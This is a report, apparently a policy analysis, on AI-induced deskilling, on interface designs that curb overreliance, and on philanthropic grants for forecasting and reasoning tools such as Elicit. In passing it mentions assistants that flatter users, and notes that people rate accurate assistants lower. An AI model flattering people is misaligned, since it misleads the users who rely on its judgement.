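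Even if the fall was real, the doctors might not have lost their skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Doctors who relax because they expect help could concentrate again once they learn there won't be any. A clinic deciding whether to worry should also consult the trial in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed doctors with different levels of experience prospectively instead of looking back through records.

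### The defence that people have always relied on tools

One defence of relying on AI is that people already rely on books, experts and calculators, and hardly anyone thinks they should stop. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers took this kind of defence furthest in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory works normally, remembers it. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind, and he believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks.

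If they are right, many of these experiments use the wrong test. Taking away Otto's notebook would be like injuring Inga's brain. He would be lost without it, but that wouldn't show that it had weakened him. Someone who will always have AI should perhaps be tested with it, and the Turkish students did very well that way. Engelbart's idea that researchers should treat a trained person and their tools as one system also suggests testing them together.

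Clark and Chalmers don't count every tool as part of the mind, however. Otto always has his notebook with him, can easily find things in it, and trusts it automatically. He also accepted each fact when he wrote it down, though they were less sure that this was necessary. A chatbot on a phone meets the first two conditions most of the time, but it fails the last because most of its answers are new to the user. Otto can sensibly trust an address he wrote himself, but automatically trusting an AI that is sometimes wrong is overreliance. A company can also change its chatbot whenever it likes, while nobody but Otto can change what his notebook says.

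The everyday examples are also weaker than they seem. A calculator is almost never wrong, and somebody who understands division will notice if they type an extra zero. Patients can't check their doctor's reasoning, but other doctors can, and examiners and courts give doctors reasons to be careful. Liu and colleagues add that some skills prepare people to learn others. A student who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even with a good calculator.

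The defence is right that losing an unaided ability isn't harmful in itself. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, and bridges haven't got worse as a result. Whether reliance does harm depends on what happens when the tool is missing or wrong.

### When reliance does harm

Lacking a good fallback for when AI is unavailable matters less often than people tend to assume. Suppose officials get 70 per cent of bed forecasts right without AI and 85 per cent with it, but after years of relying on it would get only 50 per cent right without it. If the AI is unavailable one day in a hundred, they still average nearly 85 per cent. It would have to be unavailable more than two days in five before they did worse than officials who had never used it.

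That calculation assumes all days are equally important. A cyberattack that overwhelms the hospitals' computers might also take down the AI, and a new virus might make the AI's forecasts useless when the minister needs them most. Reliance is therefore most dangerous when the tool is likely to fail in a crisis.

When people can't check an AI's work, its mistakes can do harm every day. Suppose the AI gets 10 per cent of its forecasts wrong and officials catch 80 per cent of the mistakes, so 2 per cent of the forecasts that reach the minister are wrong. A new version gets only 4 per cent wrong, but the officials are out of practice and catch only 20 per cent of the mistakes. Now 3.2 per cent of the forecasts that reach the minister are wrong, even though the AI makes less than half as many mistakes as before. Better tools may even make officials worse at checking, since people who rarely see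 a mistake get little practice at spotting one. But if the AI's error rate fell to 1 per cent, the minister would be better off than with the original version even if officials caught nothing.

Errors are also more dangerous when everyone makes the same one. Suppose each of 100 health districts has its own forecaster, who underestimates demand one year in ten. In a typical year, about ten districts run short and send patients to their neighbours. If all the districts adopt the same AI, and it underestimates demand everywhere one year in twenty, the average number of shortages halves. But the shortages now hit all 100 districts at once, so no district has spare beds for another's patients. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre in Britain similarly said of colonoscopy that a biased AI could make its mistakes "at a massive scale if left unsupervised".

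### When nobody in an organisation can judge the advice

An organisation can lose a skill through staff turnover even if no individual loses it. Suppose a ministry has 100 analysts who can all make a hospital bed forecast without AI, and a tenth of the staff leave each year. If their replacements learn only to use the AI, fewer than half of the staff will be able to make the forecast without it after seven years. Tests of individual analysts before and after they started using AI would not detect this loss, because those who had the skill kept it until they left.

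The ministry needs people who understand forecasting for more than backup. They also help it choose between competing products, notice when a question no longer fits the situation, and explain to parliament why it closed the schools. Without them, it would probably have to ask its supplier, or the AI itself, whether the AI was any good, which would make trust lock-in very hard to escape.

AI may also encourage people to take on work they can't judge. For *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI had made possible for them. Nearly 37 per cent described work that had previously been beyond their reach. Many also said they had learned new skills, so reliance and learning can go together. But Choudhuri warns that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so people have to judge it. Someone doing a job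 for the first time is badly placed to do so, and an experienced colleague probably has to check the work instead.

Poor checking of AI output may harm people other than the user. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in which 193 Turkish teachers either got a chatbot to support their teaching for a term or carried on as usual. Those with the chatbot mostly used it to write materials, and they made few changes to what it produced. Their students, who didn't know about the chatbot, became less motivated and less confident. Average exam scores didn't change overall, but they fell among students of the weaker teachers. The trial shows that an organisation can't judge an AI aid only by asking the staff who use it, though it doesn't show that the lack of revision caused the harm.

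### Making authors explain their papers

Theoretical computer scientists are already trying to deal with papers whose authors may not understand them. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) observes that it is becoming more common for AI to produce, almost entirely, papers good enough for the field's major conferences. STOC, one of those conferences, used to receive about 800 submissions a year, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665 papers.

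STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the committee's worry that people can now make progress on an important problem without understanding it or knowing why anyone cares about it. Reviewers might find a paper produced this way correct, but researchers also attend conferences to learn from each other, and an author who can't answer basic questions is little help to them.

The STOC conference lets authors and reviewers use AI and asks them to disclose how. But each submission must come with a video in which at least one author explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. In its *Author Video Instructions*, STOC asks for 20 to 30 minutes, with the author visible. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, and STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. It also limits authors to five submissions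 each and makes their names public, so that they have to stand behind their work.

The rule tests whether people understand the work and lets them produce it however they like. That suits a field in which AI is often better than people at proving theorems. It also means that at least the author learns something from each paper. A ministry could copy the idea by having an official explain an AI-assisted recommendation to colleagues before it goes to the minister.

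The video test is still easy to cheat, because an author could rehearse a talk written by AI and viewers can't question a recording. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, which is understandable, since at 25 minutes each, watching them all once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. A short live discussion would be harder to fake, but it would take more of the experts' time, which AI has already made scarcer by increasing the number of papers. The committee calls the rules an experiment. To learn from it, STOC could question a random sample of authors in person and see whether a good video predicts good answers.

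### What this means for funding AI aids

People will use AI whatever funders do, as the programmers who ignored Shen and Tamkin's instructions show. A funder's first comparison is therefore between an AI aid and the chatbot people would otherwise use. GPT Tutor did not improve test scores compared with practising alone, but it largely prevented the 17 per cent loss that came with using ordinary ChatGPT. Its value depends on whether it attracts students who would otherwise use ChatGPT or those who would otherwise practise alone, and on whether they will put up with a tool that does not give them the answer.

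The evidence of harm is strongest for people who are still learning and who let AI do the work for them. Funders should be most careful with aids for students, trainees and new officials, and should insist on testing these users without the AI. They have less reason to worry about experienced people who use AI for a task they can already do, though the Polish study is a reason to keep checking. Nothing in this research justifies refusing to fund AI aids in general. A tool that finds studies for a minister's staff gives them more evidence to consider and may give them more practice at weighing it.

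Funders could also pay for the missing research on what people can still do without AI after relying on it. Companies can see how often customers come back, but they have little reason to study this. If deskilling is about as large as the loss in Liu and colleagues' second trial, a long trial would need roughly 800 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Keeping half of them away from AI for a year would be very difficult. It might be easier to have everyone use AI but randomly assign some to do one task a week without it, then compare how well the two groups work without AI.

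How much this matters depends partly on how soon transformative AI arrives. Someone who expects it within five years can worry less about skills that fade over decades, but should worry more about whether officials can check an AI's advice during those years, when people would be making the most important decisions with its help. Someone who expects, as Gooen does, that people will hand much of this judgement to AI will care less about preserving every professional skill. But people would still need to know enough to decide when to trust the AI.

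## Designs meant to help without weakening the user

When people can choose how to use AI, those who ask it for answers tend to do worse afterwards than those who ask for explanations or hints. Designers have tried to steer everyone towards more thoughtful use by making people think before they get an answer or by withholding it.

### One job offer, two assistants

Suppose someone must decide by Friday whether to take a job that pays £6,000 a year more than their current one but adds 40 minutes to their commute each way. They paste the offer into an ordinary assistant, which recommends accepting and gives four reasons. They find the reasons sensible, ask about the pension, and accept the job. They had to judge the assistant's reasons, but nothing made them look for any it had left out.

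A questioning assistant starts by asking which way the user is leaning and why. The user writes that the money would help. The assistant asks what they would give up for it, and they work out that the extra travel comes to about 290 hours a year, so the rise pays about £20 per extra hour before tax. It then asks what would change their mind. They realise that working from home two days a week would matter more than a slightly higher salary, and that they have never asked the employer about it. They end the conversation undecided, but planning to phone the employer to ask.

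In an experiment in *Why This and Not That?* (2026), 62 people facing a big life decision wrote down their thoughts until they had nothing to add, and only then talked to an AI. The assistant in *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) pressed students for evidence about climate change and raised points of view they had missed, but would not make the decision for them.

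Asking users questions can't give them facts they don't have. If the contract makes anyone who leaves within two years repay their training costs, the assistant should say so. It makes more sense for the assistant to hold back its recommendation than to hold back facts.

### Answering first, or waiting

"Cognitive forcing" means designing a tool so that people have to think before they can accept its suggestion. In an early test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, and a quarter of them were wrong. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose for themselves first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

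When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people who were shown its suggestion straight away followed it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those with a forcing design. Across all meals, though, the two groups picked the right ingredient about equally often, 56 and 57 per cent of the time. Those averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered correct choices from about 72 to 67 per cent. Forcing also removed only part of the harm from bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design chose correctly 27 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for people with no AI.

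*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) found a similar trade-off with a language model. In the study, 400 people solved logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. Everyone answered alone, saw the AI's advice and answered again. Some advice came with a warning to check it, some had its uncertain words highlighted, and some only hinted at the answer. These changes made people rely less on bad advice, but generally less on good advice too. The warning helped people tell good advice from bad, but only on the logic puzzles. Hints made people better at trusting themselves when they were right, but took much longer to work through.

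Forcing may also be least effective for the people who most need it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI advice introduced into judgements of whether psychiatric patients would be violent. The failure was clearest among people who don't much enjoy thinking hard.

A newer design requires people to start their own draft before the AI will write for them. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) asked 398 people to write a short essay on the four-day working week. One group had an AI that would discuss the topic and ask guiding questions from the start, but would write text only once their draft contained a position and an argument for it. Text copied from the AI made up 27 per cent of their essays, compared with 47 per cent for people with an ordinary chatbot. They spent about five minutes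 longer on the essay than the chatbot group. On a second task, checking AI-written passages for errors without help, they spent five minutes less and were about as accurate.

Su and colleagues suggest that thinking early made the checking easier. But people who wrote their essays with no AI, and so presumably did the most thinking, took 21 minutes to check the passages, compared with 22 minutes for the chatbot group and 17 for the group that had to earn access. The reduction in copying may come from delay alone. Another group got the writing feature at a time taken from somebody else's session, regardless of what they had written by then, and they copied just as little. That comparison is imperfect, because the researchers recruited this group later and more than a third of its members never got the feature.

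Whether to start without AI depends on how much time there is. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of conflicting documents about a polluted town and asked them to argue for a decision. With ten minutes, people who had AI for the first third of the time scored 3.8 on average, and those who had it only for the last third scored 1.9. With 30 minutes, the late group scored higher, 5.8 against 4.5, although that gap could be due to chance. The late group also wrote less one-sided essays than people who had 30 minutes and no AI, with about as many arguments. Someone who has until Friday to answer an employer has time to think first, but an official who must brief a minister in ten minutes probably doesn't.

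### Questions and criticism

A tool can also turn its explanation into a question. It might ask whether one lazy worker proves that all workers are lazy, instead of stating that it doesn't. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* with 204 people who judged the logic of socially divisive statements. Questions helped them recognise flawed statements better than explanations did, even though the explanations came from an AI that was always right. A real assistant is sometimes wrong, and a question based on a mistaken analysis could mislead people too.

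How well people catch an AI's mistakes can depend on which questions they are asked. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some containing deliberate errors. One group had to identify what each plan assumed, and another had to say how the result would change if a step were different. People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work less often than people who answered "what if" questions, but not clearly less often than people who got no questions. Participants nevertheless found the "what if" questions more helpful, so a company that relied on user ratings would have chosen the less effective of the two.

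Other tools criticise, and Microsoft has run small trials of two kinds: critical remarks and feedback on users' own reasoning. The results suggested that both make people think more, but not that they help people make better decisions. *It makes you think* (2025) reports that people's experience of the remarks depended on how urgent and important the task was, how much they knew, whether they could act on the criticism and how responsible they felt for the result. For example, a job-seeker who can't investigate an objection before the deadline may only become anxious.

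Microsoft also tested AI criticism in meetings. Fifteen professionals compared an AI that interrupted when the discussion drifted with a display that quietly showed how the topics related to the meeting's goals. The interruptions worked but were socially awkward, and participants welcomed the display.

### Showing confidence and sources

Tools can reduce users' effort by giving them information about how far to trust an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with an AI's help. The table shows how often they agreed with the AI.

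| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Sources moved them towards the correct answer in both cases, which is unusual among these designs. However, 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who had opened a link answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who hadn't, though those who opened links may have been more careful anyway.

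Showing the AI's uncertainty has worked less well. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people AI answers to hard medical questions. Some answers had a single uncertainty score, some had a score for each step of the reasoning, and some had colours marking uncertain words. The coloured words made people agree with the AI more. The scores for each step made people check fewer outside sources, apparently because they relied on the scores instead. None of the three designs reliably improved accuracy.

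The colours may confuse people because they show how probable the model found each word, which is different from how likely a claim is to be true. A model can split its probability between "big" and "large" while describing something correctly, or give a high probability to a wrong date. The job-seeker would learn very little about whether to take the job from the colour of the word "accept".

### What people can do afterwards

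Most of these experiments show only what happened during a session, which usually lasted an hour or less. There is much less evidence that people keep any benefit, and the best of it concerns learning.

The most promising design for decisions may be one that demands little of the user. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI that predicted what a person would probably choose, then explained why its own choice was different. For the job offer, it might point out that most people compare the two salaries, but that pay per hour including travel time gives a different answer. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved people's ability to decide without AI more than ordinary explanations did, and their decisions with AI were no less accurate. This is better evidence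 of a benefit than good decisions made while using the AI, but showing that the benefit lasts would require testing people again weeks or months later.

Microsoft reports experiments in which students who took notes, with or without a language model, understood and remembered a text better in the long term than those who used only the model. Students also seem to benefit from trying problems before seeing AI explanations. Zhi and colleagues cite a mathematics experiment in which the explanations raised test scores most when students had done this.

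Tutors that withhold solutions have a more mixed record. The one in the Turkish school trial was safer than ordinary ChatGPT but no better than practising alone. Withholding also takes more time. In *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026), people writing their own mathematics problems spent about twice as long on revisions when the AI asked questions as when it told them what to change, and they rated the direct version as more practical. A fair test of a questioning tutor would have to check whether the same extra time with a textbook would help as much.

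Support that fades as skill grows is meant to avoid wasting time on people who no longer need help. A tutor might first show a complete solution, later leave out the last steps, and eventually offer only a hint on request. It is hard to know when to withdraw help. If the tutor reduces its help after three correct answers in a row on two-option questions, one in eight people who are guessing will pass on their first three questions. An hour-long experiment can't show whether fading works. Fading suits an analyst who makes a forecast every week better than someone who considers a job offer every few years.

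### Effort against popularity

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that every obstacle the researchers added made writing feel more laborious and frustrating than it did with ordinary ChatGPT. Many made it feel more laborious than writing without AI, which leaves users little reason to open the tool.

It is less clear whether people dislike demanding designs. Participants in the meal experiment found the forcing designs more complex than the simpler ones. They rated their wish to use the forcing designs frequently at 3.6 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the simpler designs, but that difference could be due to chance. The essay writers who had to earn access reported more effort but were not clearly less satisfied. A bigger concern for designers is that the people in the meal experiment who liked their system most tended to do worst when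 the AI was wrong.

These participants were paid to finish a task, whereas ordinary users can switch to a chatbot that just gives them answers, so the ratings may understate the problem. Suppose a strict tutor keeps 20 of 100 students and teaches each of them ten units of material, while a milder one keeps 70 and teaches each of them four. The milder tutor produces 280 units of learning and the strict one 200. But a company that counts only returning users might prefer a product that keeps 90 students by giving them the answers, even if it teaches them nothing.

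The most widespread features, such as source links and warnings that AI makes mistakes, require the least effort from users. More demanding designs exist mainly as prototypes, advice and optional settings, and no forcing or questioning design has become the normal way to use a popular chatbot. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* recommends questions to product designers but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with real users. Google's Gemini has an optional "Guided Learning" mode, which Su and colleagues used for the question-asking part of their assistant.

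Default settings might change that. In Su and colleagues' experiment, users who earned the right to have the assistant write for them still had to switch it out of its questioning mode. Only 46 of the 98 people who earned that right used it. People may put up with more questions than companies expect if questions are the default, though writers who could choose between products might be less patient.

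Koon (2025) argues in *Developing "Full Stack" Augmented Human Intelligence* that better human reasoning is far from inevitable because so much of the effort in AI goes into productivity and more capable models. Only part of this neglected work is an obvious gap for philanthropists to fill. Google and Microsoft already pay for short experiments on these designs, and a donor who built another chatbot that questions its users would have to compete with their products for people who can leave at any time.

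Donors could add more by paying for trials that last a school year and test people without AI at the end, which companies have little reason to run. They could also concentrate on schools, hospitals and ministries, where the institution chooses the tool and can value skill over convenience. Some remedies don't need a product at all, such as a ministry telling its analysts to write down their own forecast before they open the AI's.

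## What philanthropic money has paid for and what came of it

Donors have spent tens of millions of dollars on forecasting research and AI aids since 2018, much of it through a few organisations. They have also paid many individuals to build prototypes in a few months. Elicit, the best-known tool to result, grew out of grants made for another purpose.

### From Ought to Elicit

Open Philanthropy gave Ought $525,000 in May 2018. It expected this and a grant from Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers, to pay for up to three new staff. In November 2019 it gave Ought a second grant of $1 million over two years, again letting Ought decide how to use the money. The third grant, in January 2020, was for $1,593,333, an amount that Open Philanthropy says a committee set by combining its members' judgements.

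Open Philanthropy was attracted by Ought's research on "factored cognition", which it thought was relevant to AI alignment. Factored cognition means splitting a hard question into small pieces that different people or machines can answer. Funding specifically for the research assistant, Elicit, came only later. Longterm Wiki's *Unrestricted donation*, an entry in a database of grants, lists $5 million in May 2022 for building it. Including the smaller grants listed there, Ought and Elicit had received at least $8.5 million by January 2023.

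Private investors then took over the funding. Elicit raised $9 million when it became a company, and another $22 million in February 2025, at a valuation of $100 million. Elicit said more than 400,000 researchers were using it every month by then, twice as many as in September 2023. Its customers include a consulting firm that advises governments.

This is how seed funding is supposed to work, but it doesn't show how much difference the grants made. Suppose they made a tool like Elicit available to 400,000 researchers three months sooner, and that it saves each of them an hour a month. That is 1.2 million hours for $8.5 million, or about $7 an hour. If a rival would have released an equally good tool a week later, the grants gained researchers only that week, and the cost is about $92 an hour. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and neither measures whether those researchers reached better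 conclusions.

Elicit is also an awkward case for people who want donors to identify the decision a tool will improve before they pay for it. Ought could not have named one in 2018, so a funder who strictly required this would have turned it down.

### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was also a major funder of forecasting. In February 2025, it granted the Forecasting Research Institute $10,080,000 over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*). Its much smaller grants included $550,000 for tools such as Fatebook, which people use to record their own predictions (Open Philanthropy, *Sage software tools for forecasting*), and $100,000 towards a test of language models' forecasting (Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Research Institute forecasting benchmark*).

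In December 2025, Coefficient Giving said in its newsletter that it had opened a call for proposals on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. It planned to spend $8–10 million, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million lasting six months to two years. Applications closed on 6 February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It would still assess the proposals but expected to fund fewer than planned.

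The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Neither notice explains the closure or lists the grants that came out of the call. Abramovitch's attack on forecasting grants appeared in April, so it didn't prompt the closure. The closure is weak evidence about the value of AI aids, because a funder could have published the same notices whether it had lost faith in the aids or was only reorganising its budget.

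The call had asked for work that companies might not do by themselves. Coefficient Giving expected companies to stop their models inventing academic papers and court cases, because customers would notice, but to leave subtler errors and biases that didn't hurt sales. It invited experiments on how much better informed people are after talking to an AI, and tests of whether a model can identify its own biases. It preferred to fund tests whose results would appear on a public website, with new models added as they came out. It also gave applicants credit for evidence that people who make high-stakes decisions wanted the product.

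Forecasting projects will now presumably have to compete for funding with other work on AI. A reader of Abramovitch's post had argued for something similar, saying that little would be left of Rosenberg's defence of forecasting without its arguments about AI. Rosenberg broadly agreed that funders should compare the two, since most of his institute's money had gone to forecasts about AI or to automating forecasting. Tools for other subjects, such as a better way for health ministries to predict demand for hospital beds, might struggle to compete for money set aside for AI.

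### Stipends and small grants

The most direct attempt to start new projects was the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, which ran from 14 July to 3 October 2025. The foundation, which helps found new organisations, offered fellows stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for the 12 weeks, a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area and advice from experts. Fellows were to plan and build prototypes of epistemic and coordination tools, then present them to possible funders, including the foundation. The foundation made the ambitious claim that the fellowship "could be decisive in averting existential risk".

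According to a reply to readers of Forethought's newsletter, people are taking several of the projects further, "in several cases with FLF's support", and the foundation hasn't decided whether to run more fellowships. It is encouraging that the work continued after the stipends ended, but support from the original funder is weaker evidence of a project's value than new investors or regular users would be.

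The Cosmos Institute, which funds AI prototypes and runs philosophy seminars, makes much smaller grants. It runs a joint grant programme with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group. Each winner in the second round got $1,000 to $10,000 and 90 days to build a prototype, according to Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*. One project labels social-media posts whose claims differ from their sources. Another aims for an AI that doesn't flatter people but is still enjoyable to use, which would be valuable if it worked, because users tend to rate accurate assistants lower.

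Cosmos Institute's largest group so far has 80 projects, 33 of them in the joint programme with FIRE. If each got $10,000, the most that the earlier round paid, the group would cost $800,000. The projects include a voice examiner that makes users defend their ideas, and an index of whether legislators who use AI still judge for themselves. Among earlier grant winners, Paul de Font-Reaulx went on to co-found Sophron Research, a nonprofit that tests AI, and Cheng-Wei Hu built a learning app that reached second place on Product Hunt, a website where people vote for new products. Others have published at major computer science conferences.

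A reader of the announcement listed several projects that trace, compare or check claims, and asked where they would eventually converge. Small grants are good for trying many ideas, but combining a source tracer and a confidence checker into a tool that a ministry could rely on would cost much more.

Other funders support AI aids as part of a wider programme:

- The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, awards $4.5–5.5 million a year across everything it funds. In *Automating Research and Forecasting*, the Foresight Institute invites proposals for forecasting systems and open-source research assistants, with grants typically from $10,000 to over $300,000. It has already paid for an open-source forecasting assistant and a test of whether debate between AI systems improves forecasts. It also wants to automate whole research projects, which goes beyond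 helping people reason.
- EA Funds, which distributes money from donors in effective altruism, launched a Transformative AI Fund in 2026 with about $1 million. EA Funds expects to make grants that are mostly below $150,000, with forecasting as a supporting area. The new fund takes over from the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, averaging about $42,000. One of them was $50,000 for Ought in 2019.
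- The Packard Foundation, a large American charity from outside this community, gave $250,000 in 2026 for an AI tool that would help policymakers understand public opinion through citizens' assemblies. Packard Foundation's *The Change Org Charitable Foundation* gives the project 12 months.

All of these funders are private. Public research agencies may well support similar work under headings such as computer science or psychology, which makes their contribution hard to count.

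### Is the field neglected?

Investors now spend far more than donors on the most marketable tools. Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) reported that the London forecasting company Mantic had raised $4 million. Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов* (2026), an article written by an AI agent, reported that Mantic raised another $25 million a year later, after its system beat all 676 human entrants in the Metaculus Cup. The article calls these entrants professional forecasters, but anyone can enter the cup.

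Sooth Labs, which former Meta employees founded to forecast political and market events for businesses, was raising about $50 million in April 2026 at a valuation of roughly $335 million. Its backers include Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026). The round would be at least five times the size of Coefficient Giving's entire planned call. Forecasting companies may also be able to fund themselves by trading, if the founders who described their profits to Alexander are right.

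Elicit, Mantic and Sooth Labs have together raised about $110 million, if Sooth Labs got the amount it hoped for. This excludes what the big AI companies spend on the research features of their general assistants, which is probably much more. A donor who funds another literature search tool or general forecaster would therefore add little to what investors already provide.

But money for forecasting businesses doesn't necessarily pay for forecasts that the public needs, or for checking whether the products are any good. Donors have paid for more of the checking. Metaculus has received millions of dollars in grants, and its contests gave Mantic a public record to show investors. ForecastBench, which seems to have grown out of the $100,000 benchmark grant, gives companies another way to show how well their products forecast. That grant was probably among the best value of these grants, because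 a cheap test can influence how others spend much larger sums.

Tools for tracing claims or helping the public deliberate look more neglected, since the grants that pay specifically for them are mostly small. But companies also do some of this work. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, and SpaceXAI runs the AI that writes many of X's Community Notes. The funding gap is clearest for independent tests and for users who can't pay, and much less clear for AI aids as a whole.

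### What would count as success

A donor could ask whether people still use a tool a year after the grant, whether those users make large decisions, and whether anyone can name a decision that changed because of it. The table applies these tests to the work with the most public information.

| Funded work | Still in use after a year | Used for large decisions | Decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|
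| Elicit | Yes | Possibly, through consultants who advise governments | None public |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Yes (ForecastBench) | Yes, by its own account | Its own funder's call for better AI tests |
| 2025 fellowship | Several projects continue | Not known | None public |
| Cosmos Institute grants | A few led to a product or organisation | Not known | None public |

Only the Forecasting Research Institute has a public claim to have passed all three tests, and its clearest example is a decision by the organisation that funds it. Rosenberg adds in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* (2026) that the institute has done commissioned research for Coefficient Giving's own grants. It has also given presentations to the Congressional Budget Office and the British government's science department. Senior American national-security officials were interested in ForecastBench's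 finding that AI might soon match the best human forecasters, but that does not mean they acted on it.

Rosenberg says the institute has shown its confidential cases to its funders and asked them to judge the cases' value. This is a reasonable way to handle confidential work, but outsiders can't tell whether the funders were convinced. The institute also has targets for how often prominent publications cite it. Citations show that people have noticed a forecast, but they don't show whether it changed any policy.

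Most of the smaller grants will probably fail all three tests, and their funders expect this. EA Funds says that most of its grants will achieve little and that an occasional great success has to make up for the rest. This makes it hard to know when to stop funding. Suppose one grant in 20 leads to a tool that people still use a year later. A funder who makes 20 such grants has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no successes, so having none would prove very little. After 100 grants, that chance falls to 0.6 per cent. The Cosmos Institute had backed more than 100 projects by its second round with FIRE, so a survey of which ones still have users would be informative, and it wouldn't cost much.

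The survey would have to include the failures. Funders naturally announce the app that did well and the winner who started an organisation, so readers can't tell whether these are two successes out of ten or out of 150. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports that assess the impact of its grants. These would be more useful if they covered each project again a year later, whether or not it had gone well.

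### When software becomes cheap to build

Several of these programmes pay talented people to build prototypes. Such funding will matter less if, as Forethought expects, AI takes over the development work and the scarce inputs become computing power, trust and ways to check quality. Costs would shift in the same direction even if AI only made human developers much faster.

Suppose a tool costs $100,000 in programmers' time, $10,000 in computing and $50,000 for trials with real users. If $10,000 of extra computing can replace the programmers, the total falls from $160,000 to $70,000, and the trials' share of it rises from 31 to 71 per cent. A funder who still paid mainly for programming would be funding work that had become cheap.

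The effect on the small grants is mixed. An AI may soon be able to build in an afternoon a prototype that would have taken a grantee 90 days. But at least a dozen of the Cosmos Institute's 80 projects are benchmarks, indexes or audits, and good ways to measure tools should become more valuable as the number of tools grows. The fellowship may also have been worth more for the people it brought into the field than for the software they wrote.

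Forethought suggests that funders start early on data that takes people time to produce, such as large sets of human judgements about what a wise decision looks like, or records of how researchers argue with each other while they work. Funders could also look for ways for an AI to generate its own training data, as game-playing systems do by playing against themselves, if there is good reason to think this would lead it towards the truth. Such a method might keep improving as computing power grew, but nobody has shown that one exists for questions such as what a government owes to future generations.

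Few donors in this field could match an AI company's budget for computing power, so Forethought wants them to persuade richer organisations to contribute and to help those organisations choose which tools to build. Persuading them costs little compared with what they could contribute. But this approach also leaves more of the design to organisations with interests of their own, which is one reason to pay for independent tests at the same time.

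EA Funds thinks there are too few good organisations to use the money philanthropists could give. It cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that people who have grown rich from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to what philanthropists intend to spend. It also says that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens. Ought's history gives this some support, although Open Philanthropy had already given Ought ten times as much as the Long-Term Future Fund later did.

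The two arguments are compatible. If the money arrives, donors could afford the computing power, and if AI does the programming, a new organisation will need fewer engineers. It would still need a reputation for accuracy and working relationships with the people it hopes to advise, which take time to build. A grant-maker who accepts both arguments should care less about whether an applicant can build the tool and more about who will check it and who has agreed to use it. A ministry that wants a year's record of its analysts' forecasts, their reasons and the outcomes has to start keeping it a year before it is needed, however fast the software improves.
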